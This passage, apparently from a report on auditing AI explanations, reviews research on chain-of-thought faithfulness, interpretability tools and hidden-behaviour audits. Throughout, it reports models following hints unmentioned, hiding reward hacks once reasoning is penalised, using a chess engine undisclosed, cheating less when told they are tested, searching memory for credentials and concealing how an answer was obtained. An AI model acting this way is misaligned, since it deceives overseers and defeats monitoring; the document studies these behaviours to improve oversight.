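### Hints that require calculation

A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to work out a more complicated hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simple hints stated the wrong answer in the question's metadata. A complex hint might give it as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26.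 Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for answer C.

The team measured how often each model followed a hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation. The experiment does not show whether the other models failed to solve the complex hints or became less willing to use them once they had to reason explicitly.

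This is encouraging for anyone who monitors reasoning to catch complicated misconduct, such as a multi-step plan. It helps much less with discrimination. Marking down applicants from a certain postcode takes no calculation, so a model could do it without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that models tended to write out the calculation even when they could have solved the hint without it. The researchers don't know why, and warn that models could stop doing this if developers train them against a monitor that reads the reasoning.

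### Cues in emails and files

In a business system, an improper influence is more likely to come from a customer's file than from an obvious hint in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on tasks in which they could tailor the answer to a user's preferences. One task concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned, such as emails. Some versions summarised the leaning plainly, while others left the model to infer it from raw messages.

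The researchers counted the reasoning as open only if it included a decision to tailor the answer, not just a passing mention of the preference. For all 15 models, the reasoning included this decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when the model had to infer it. Unstated tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools than with user messages.

Asking models to be more open did not reliably help. When told to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it shaped the answer, seven models showed a smaller difference and four a larger one. In four of those seven, the difference shrank mainly because unstated tailoring became more common with user messages as well.

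Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rate the tailored one as more suspicious about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by at most 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool.

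### Incomplete or unfaithful?

The hint test counts every omission as a failure. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that any readable account must leave things out, so a missing hint may only show that the account is incomplete. They took accounts that had failed the hint test and checked them in other ways, such as replacing the account with three dots to see whether the answer changed, or making the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For some models, more than half of the accounts that had failed the hint test passed one of these checks.

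When models generated 16 accounts for the same question, the small model Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor's hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases, while two Llama models did so in less than 50%. Extra attempts hardly increased mentions of hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. A further analysis showed that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer partly by changing the reasoning the model writes.

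The objection is fair, but it only partly reassures a regulator. An applicant receives one letter, and if that letter omits the decisive reason, it doesn't help that another draft would have included it. Under Regulation B, an incomplete notice can break the law even if everything in it is true. The three-dots check also shows only that the reasoning influenced the answer, which a misleading argument can do too. The most useful result for an auditor is that generating a dozen or more accounts of one decision sometimes reveals a reason that a single account omits.

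### Predicting related answers

Mayne and colleagues test whether an explanation helps an observer to predict the model. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, which is another language model, sees the case, the decision and a second patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts the decision for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

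normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised an observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. A negative gain would mean the explanations misled the observer. The explanation concerns only the first patient, so it cannot simply reveal the answer for the second.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Five models, some of them also among the 18, served as observers. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on health, business and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. They also helped when the observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

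Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models had special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the model family, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But the unrelated models' explanations still produced gains of 28% to 33%, so most of the benefit came from information that any capable model could supply.

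Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men. A preference for saving women explains both choices, but the stated principle explains only the first.

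Explanations of such moral dilemmas had an average gain of only 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Encouragingly, when the task was to predict people's incomes, changes to race or sex did not make misleading explanations more likely, although changes to education or occupation did.

### Why both tests can be right

Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan and its explanation cites high debt and unstable income. Both affect its decisions, so reading the explanation helps people predict its decisions on similar applications more accurately. But the file also contains a branch manager's note recommending refusal, and the model would have approved the loan without it. The explanation fails the hint test because it omits the note. It passes the prediction test because the similar applications differ in debt and income but don't test the note's effect.

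The hint test covers one known influence, usually an improper one, while the prediction test averages over ordinary features in a setting where the model has no clear incentive to hide anything. Even the best model's explanations eliminated little more than a third of the observers' errors, and an average can't establish whether the explanation of a particular refusal is accurate. The prediction test has mainly covered yes-or-no decisions, not long answers.

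Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to lose their value as better models stop following hints, but all eleven models that Dhoot and colleagues tested later in 2026 still followed simple ones. Hint tests and the prediction test are complementary, and a supplier that reported only the prediction test could present a model with a serious hidden bias as explainable.

### Penalising the written reasoning

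Training can also change how much a model's reasoning reveals. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. If its chain of thought openly discusses the hack, a developer might want to penalise such passages. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate how such training affects written reasoning.

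*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that did not contribute to any released model. During the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

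If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks and concluded that the model was behaving better.

A regulator could easily create the same pressure. If a credit model failed certification whenever its reasoning included postcode, the supplier's easiest fix might be to train the model not to mention it. We cannot tell from one small run how strong this effect would be elsewhere, but it is a good reason to base penalties on what a model does rather than on what appears in its reasoning.

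### What an auditor can infer

When a model's explanation includes a bad reason, the auditor has a lead that nobody may have thought of before. This doesn't yet prove that the model used the reason, because a model can mention a professor or a postcode without relying on it. The auditor should remove or change that detail in the input and run the model again, as with a suspicious area on a heat map. If the decision changes, the finding no longer depends on whether the explanation was faithful.

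The less often a model discloses a kind of reason, the less an auditor can conclude when its account omits one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that GPT-OSS-120B repeated an earlier decision, and that its reasoning would mention that decision only if it had mattered. In Young's tests, the model acknowledged 84.9% of all hints that changed its answer. At that rate, an omission would lower the probability to 13%. But the model acknowledged only 16.7% of the hints about its own earlier answers, and at that rate an omission lowers the probability only to 45%. Before treating an omission as evidence, an auditor therefore has to test the same model with the suspected reason planted and measure how often its account mentions it.

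When a model describes its own actions, an auditor can compare the description with a record of them. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play 20 games as a test of its own chess ability. The model used a chess engine in every game and never disclosed this in its final output, though the record of each run showed it. Hoang doubts that the instructions clearly ruled out an engine. After Hoang added a definition of "own ability", the model did not use the engine in any of five further games.

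*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports another small test, in which Claude Fable 5.2 described its programs with slightly different numbers from those in the code. The differences changed what the programs did, and the solutions looked honest until peralice read the code. In one test environment, the model also cheated in 34% of runs normally but in 7% when the prompt said that it was part of a benchmark. A model's explanations may therefore be less reliable in ordinary use than in an announced audit.

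Logs and code record what a model did, but not why it refused a particular applicant. If the model's own explanation never mentions postcode and the auditor still suspects that postcode affected the decision, the auditor's remaining options are to change the postcode and run the model again, or to look for evidence in the network's internal activations.

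## Is evidence from inside the network better?

Evidence from inside a network can reveal things that a model's answers and written reasoning leave out, and Anthropic now uses it to investigate models before release. But it is not yet a dependable way to find hidden faults. In a benchmark of 56 language models with planted behaviours, an automated auditor did best with tools that only send prompts and read the replies. Internal evidence is most convincing when a researcher changes something inside the network and the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

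### Finding information in activations

An activation is the number that a unit in a network outputs for a particular input. A language model produces a long list of activations, h, for each token at each layer. The simplest way to read the list is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from it. To look for postcodes in a bank's language model, an auditor could run the model on applications from two districts, record the activations at one layer and fit

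p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that an application came from the first district, and fitting the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe also works on new applications, the activations contain information about the district. TCAV, the concept test described earlier, starts with the same kind of classifier.

The model may still ignore that information. The application states the postcode, so some trace of it very likely reaches the activations. Suppose a layer has just two units, h₁, which is 1 for one district and 0 for the other, and h₂, which measures debt. One model calculates the risk as 3h₂ and another as 3h₂ + 2h₁. A probe would identify the district perfectly in both, but only the second model treats the districts differently.

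Like TCAV, a probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. Reading the units one by one would avoid this, but for years that seemed hopeless. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few "features", which it picks from a much longer list. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the technique to a model of brain recordings, gives the standard form. In simplified notation, it is

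z = max(0, E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where x is the list of activations, z holds the strength of each feature and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. A common version keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6), b is zero, and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations from 1.2 units of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 units of the third alone. If k is 1, it has to use the third. A researcher then looks up the texts in which that feature is strongest and, if they all mention farms, might label it "rural address". The researcher didn't have to suspect rural addresses beforehand, but the label is only a guess based on those texts.

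Anthropic has since developed a tool that describes activations in sentences, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model writes a description of an activation, and another rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, and the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a specific source that the text never named. The team found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens.

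### Changing an activation

To find out whether the bank's model uses the district, the auditor can change h₁ from 1 to 0 and leave everything else alone. In the example, the first model's risk score stays the same and the second model's score falls by 2. Researchers call this intervention ablation when they switch an activation off, and steering when they push activations in a chosen direction.

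An intervention supports a causal claim because the auditor controls what changes. In ordinary applications, people in one district may also have more debt, so h₁ could be higher for rejected applicants even if the model's score doesn't depend on h₁. If the auditor changes only h₁, debt cannot explain a difference in the score.

In preliminary work at Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Weakening a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A correlation could have shown only that the feature was active when the model answered wrongly, not that it contributed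 to the errors.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because, as with removing a single input, another unit that holds the same information can compensate and hide the effect of switching off h₁. Even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the activation represents. If h₁ also reflected the distance to the nearest branch, the experiment would show that h₁ matters but not which of the two facts the model uses.

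The result can also depend on the size and direction of the change. In its April 2026 pre-release report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a case in which the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. A feature that the researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time. Weakening the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means, which suggests that the feature caused the search. But strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. An auditor who had tried only one direction would not have learned that both reduce the searching.

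### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a fault that someone else has planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective related to reward hacking, and four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. It also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which models deliberately did badly on tests, and investigators could not identify those models from prompts and outputs alone. Both results give some support to letting auditors see more than prompts and outputs, but a handful of teams and models cannot show which tools make the difference.

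Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to answer that question on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The team then trained all of them not to confess. An automated auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The auditor succeeded if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

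With ordinary chat alone, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which had the target model write the user's next message or continue an answer that the tester had begun, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three needs access to activations.

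Tools that read or changed activations helped only on the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had received stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty did worst, with a 22.3% success rate across all models. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the auditor wasted time on false leads.

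In one case, internal evidence made a large difference. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI regulation. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

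The AI auditor often failed even when it had the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions. A human expert or a more capable AI auditor might have followed it up, so the benchmark measures a tool and its user together. The planted behaviours may also be easier to detect than natural ones, because the extra training changed only a small part of each network.

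Later tools have produced better results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated auditors investigate the model from the Marks game using the team's activation descriptions. These auditors found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than auditors with other tools. Unlike auditors in earlier work, they could also succeed without the data that had caused it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison also helps an auditor find hidden behaviour, but a bank that bought a finished model might not have the original.

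### Simpler methods and random networks

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly against simpler methods on practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less computation. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

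*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that matters more for a regulator. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations, or shortcuts, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says this happened repeatedly, with promising results disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

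These comparisons mostly test how well a method detects something the researcher has already named and can supply examples of. This favours probes, which learn directly from those examples. The argument for sparse autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, as with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, but varied prompts worked even better on that model.

Readable features also may not reflect anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found readable features by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Common overall scores often could not separate these features from those of trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on patterns from its input. The word "farm" produces similar activations each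 time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a "farm" feature in a network that has learned nothing about farms. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing any result with one from a random network, much as a randomisation check does for heat maps.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the warning to probes and even to some causal analyses. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found "responses" in its brain because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. An auditor could make the same mistake. If the auditor tests 10,000 features that have no connection with loan refusals, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 100 features will still appear to be connected.

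A good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

### Reading single neurons

Some researchers now think the move away from neurons was a mistake. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

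Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better-designed networks, and argues that many apparent mixtures have a history that makes sense. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. But the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

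Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many specialist subnetworks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.

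Goodfire has a commercial interest in this work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. But research elsewhere points to the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoders.

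In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded to both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the Bible. Both times, it added the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

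However, a model can be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is readable. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. An auditor could not read 286,000 neuron descriptions for every word of a refusal letter, even if each description were perfect.

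Neurons have the same weakness as sparse autoencoders in practical detection. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How much of a model's behaviour is explained?

Most of the percentages researchers report that seem to answer this question describe only activations or single neurons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can rebuild activations from descriptions of them well enough to account for 60% to 80% of the variance. On this scale, always guessing the average activation would score 0% and a perfect reconstruction would score 100%. The lost part could still affect whether the model refuses a loan, because a small change in activations can change the output a lot.

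Tigges and colleagues measured something closer to the model's behaviour. They switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had guessed from the neuron's description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible guesses could have repaired. They tested one neuron at a time, so the figure does not show how errors would add up across thousands of neurons replaced together.

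The refusal experiment by Goel and colleagues does measure how much of a behaviour one feature accounts for. Accuracy had fallen by 51.9 percentage points, and weakening the feature restored 44.9 of them, or about 87%. But the experiment covered only one behaviour of an older model, on 129 simple questions. Other interventions work less well. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to change Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded only about half the time.

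None of these figures can be turned into a share of everything a large model does. A supplier who wrote that its tools "explain 80% of the model" would have to specify what the 80% is a percentage of.

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that models do not mention and finding its causes, partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

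### Internal evidence before release

A developer can use internal evidence without a complete explanation of the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. During training, the company sampled records of the model's work and measured features that it had linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged a record if one of these features was stronger than in about 99% of a comparison set. Software then grouped the flagged records and removed harmless ones, such as fiction about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

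In one episode from internal use, an early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. It then submitted the answer without disclosing how it got it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. These activations suggest that the model found the answer by accident and then chose to hide how it got it. However, its written reasoning had already revealed the concealment by discussing how to make the margin look plausible.

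Internal evidence added more when Anthropic checked whether the model recognised tests. In automated audits, the model showed signs of recognising a test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without mentioning it. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In ordinary internal use, such signs appeared in only seven of about 2,700 turns. When researchers took an earlier version of the model and suppressed the activations linked to being tested, misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. A regulator who watched only the model's behaviour during an audit could therefore judge it too favourably.

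These measurements are still rough. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic also struggled to use internal features to explain why training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found the cause. Many of the analyses used earlier versions of the model, so they do not fully describe the final version.

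Claims about what a model "knows" need particular care because they depend on labels that researchers have given to features or on descriptions that can contain false details. In its later report on Claude Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that internal evidence indicates it is aware they are transgressive. An outsider can check whether the model took a harmful action much more easily than whether it was aware of transgressing.

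In the most persuasive case, the internal evidence led to something people could check directly. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of their activations referred to the other language well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

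## How would a mandatory test be run?

Most of the parts needed for a mandatory test already exist. The most important is a trial of the explainable-AI method on models with planted faults, which measures how often it finds them. A matching trial on clean models measures how often it raises a false alarm. Even a good method produces many false alarms when few of the submitted models are faulty, so a flag should start an inquiry rather than decide whether the supplier may sell the model.

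### The procedure in outline

The most detailed template comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, present its AI Assessment Catalog, which is meant for both developers and auditors. For each type of risk, the developer describes the possible damage, sets criteria, documents the measures taken and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A mandatory test could combine these requirements with the checks that researchers have developed:

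1. The supplier states a claim about the model that a test could prove wrong.
2. The examiner fixes the explanation method, its settings, the reference input and the pass marks before seeing any results.
3. The supplier gives the examiner access to the model, the training data and the records.
4. The examiner runs a randomisation check on the method.
5. The examiner tries the method on models with planted faults and on clean models.
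6. The examiner uses the method to explain a sample of the submitted model's real decisions.
7. The examiner tests each suspected fault by changing the input or the training data.
8. The examiner reports the results, including anything the supplier withheld.
9. The examiner repeats the relevant steps when the model changes.

### A claim that can fail

Suppose a company submits a pneumonia classifier like the one that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens. A useful claim would be that erasing or swapping marks outside the patient's body changes the predicted probability of pneumonia by less than 2 percentage points in at least 99% of adult chest X-rays. This claim specifies the patients, the change to the image and the tolerance, whereas "Our model is explainable" is useless because no result could contradict it.

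This claim is about the model's behaviour, so an examiner with a list of marks can test it without an explanation method. The examiner uses an explanation method to find marks missing from the list.

The catalogue also requires criteria with target values, and Poretschkin and colleagues want developers to justify any criterion that is not numerical. The developer chooses the targets, but in a mandatory test the supervisor would have to set or at least approve them.

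Some of the catalogue's suggested criteria would also need to change. For image classifiers, one such criterion is whether a heat map highlights the parts of the image that people consider relevant. This measures how plausible the explanation seems to people rather than how faithfully it reflects what the model does.

### The supplier's conflict of interest

The examiner chooses the settings because the supplier wants to pass, which makes a mandatory test adversarial. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial situations from cooperative ones. In a cooperative situation, such as debugging its own model, a developer wants the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan to someone who may challenge the decision would prefer one that is hard to contest.

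When several explanations are defensible, the supplier can pick the one most favorable to it without falsifying anything. Bordt and colleagues point out that it can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the model itself and the reference data. On German Credit, a public dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

They also show the effect of the reference data with an artificial example of two groups, which could stand for men and women. They use SHAP to explain the same decision twice, once with the person's own group as the reference and once with the whole population. Switching from the group to the population moves almost all of the credit from one feature to the other.

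Fixing the method, settings and reference data in advance removes three of these choices, but the supplier still chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but even where they agreed, their SHAP explanations could differ considerably. A supplier could therefore train several equally accurate models and submit the one with the most favorable explanations. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner would have clear grounds to object. The best safeguard is to base the verdict on how the submitted model responds when the examiner changes its inputs, because favorable explanations do not alter that response.

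A supplier can make explanations misleading on purpose, so the examiner should run the method with its own software on cases it chooses. The method and the pass marks can be public, but the examiner should keep the planted faults and the test cases secret until the supplier has submitted the final model.

Supervisors would need tools to run a mandatory test. In *Project Noor*, the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is trying to build such tools for finance with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The planned prototype combines explanation methods with risk analysis so that supervisors can independently examine a bank's model and test its fairness and robustness. BIS listed the project as ongoing as of August 2025. Banks remain responsible for explaining their models. Noor could give examiners the software for a test, but it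 is not meant to set definitive standards, so someone else would have to decide what counts as passing.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the supplier's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, for instance by comparing error rates between groups. This is good advice about the supplier's explanations, but it is less convincing for a method that the examiner runs, because someone must suspect tokens before testing for them directly. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care mainly that the examiner designs and carries out the tests.

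### Choosing and fixing the method

A regulator might approve a list of methods. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) show what such a list could look like. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and brevity, decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires, and then combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

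For Article 86, the right of an affected person to an explanation, the score is

S = (F + R + C) / 3

where F stands for faithfulness, R for robustness and C for low complexity. Each is a weighted average of the relevant ratings, divided by 5. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. SHAP received 5 for not naming irrelevant inputs and 5 for not omitting relevant ones, so F is 1. It received 4 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation, so R is 0.8. Its rating for brevity was 3, so C is 0.6 and the total is 0.8. The same calculation gives LIME 0.4.

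SHAP also scored highest for the provider's duties under Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation under Article 11 and Annex IV (0.76). For the documentation, Sovrano and colleagues excluded LIME and other methods that explain only single decisions, because the documentation has to describe the model as a whole.

These scores can help a developer draw up a shortlist, but they would make a poor legal test because a strength in one area can offset a failure in another. Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, had the second-highest score for Article 86, at 0.68. Yet it had the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory for that article. A legal test would need a minimum for each required property as well as an average.

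The ratings are also judgements about methods in general. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them from the literature and then revised every one. They did not test the methods on a particular model, although a method's performance can vary greatly between networks. SHAP's top rating for not omitting relevant inputs is doubtful too, since an input with a score of zero can still matter. The researchers found that the rankings stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings. They say the scores are not proof of compliance.

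The examiner should choose a method that suits the claim and the type of network, and record the choice in enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation. The record should include the random seed, the number of samples, the reference input and the order in which the tester removed features, because Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which the results changed with each of these.

For the pneumonia classifier, the examiner might choose Grad-CAM, computed from the last convolutional layer and the raw score for pneumonia. The record must also state when a model is flagged, for example if more than a quarter of the heat lies outside the body in at least 10% of the maps. The supplier should be able to object at this stage, for example because Grad-CAM does not suit its network, but not after the results are known.

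### Access to the model

The access the supplier grants determines which of these steps are possible. Bordt and colleagues compare two examiners, one who can only submit inputs and read the results and one who also has the source code and training data. Levels of access between these two are also useful. An examiner who receives only the supplier's explanations cannot test their faithfulness.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What remains out of reach |
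|---|---|---|
| The supplier's explanations only | Judge whether they are clear | Checking whether they are true |
| Submitting inputs and reading outputs | Run LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches; change inputs; compare groups of people | Grad-CAM; randomising the weights |
| Weights and activations as well | Run Grad-CAM and integrated gradients; randomise the weights | Training comparable models with planted faults |
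| Training code and data as well | Plant faults, retrain and trace a fault to its source | Proving that the model has no other faults |

The supplier must also have kept the right records. The catalogue requires developers to store the training and test data, the weights, the training settings and the exact versions of the software libraries. If a model's results involve chance, developers may also need to store the random seeds. Without these records, an examiner who receives a complaint in December might be unable to reconstruct the model that refused the loan in March.

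### Trying the method on known models

The catalogue already requires a test of the explanation method itself, which Poretschkin and colleagues call a sanity check. They give the example of retraining an image classifier on random labels and comparing the heat maps, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

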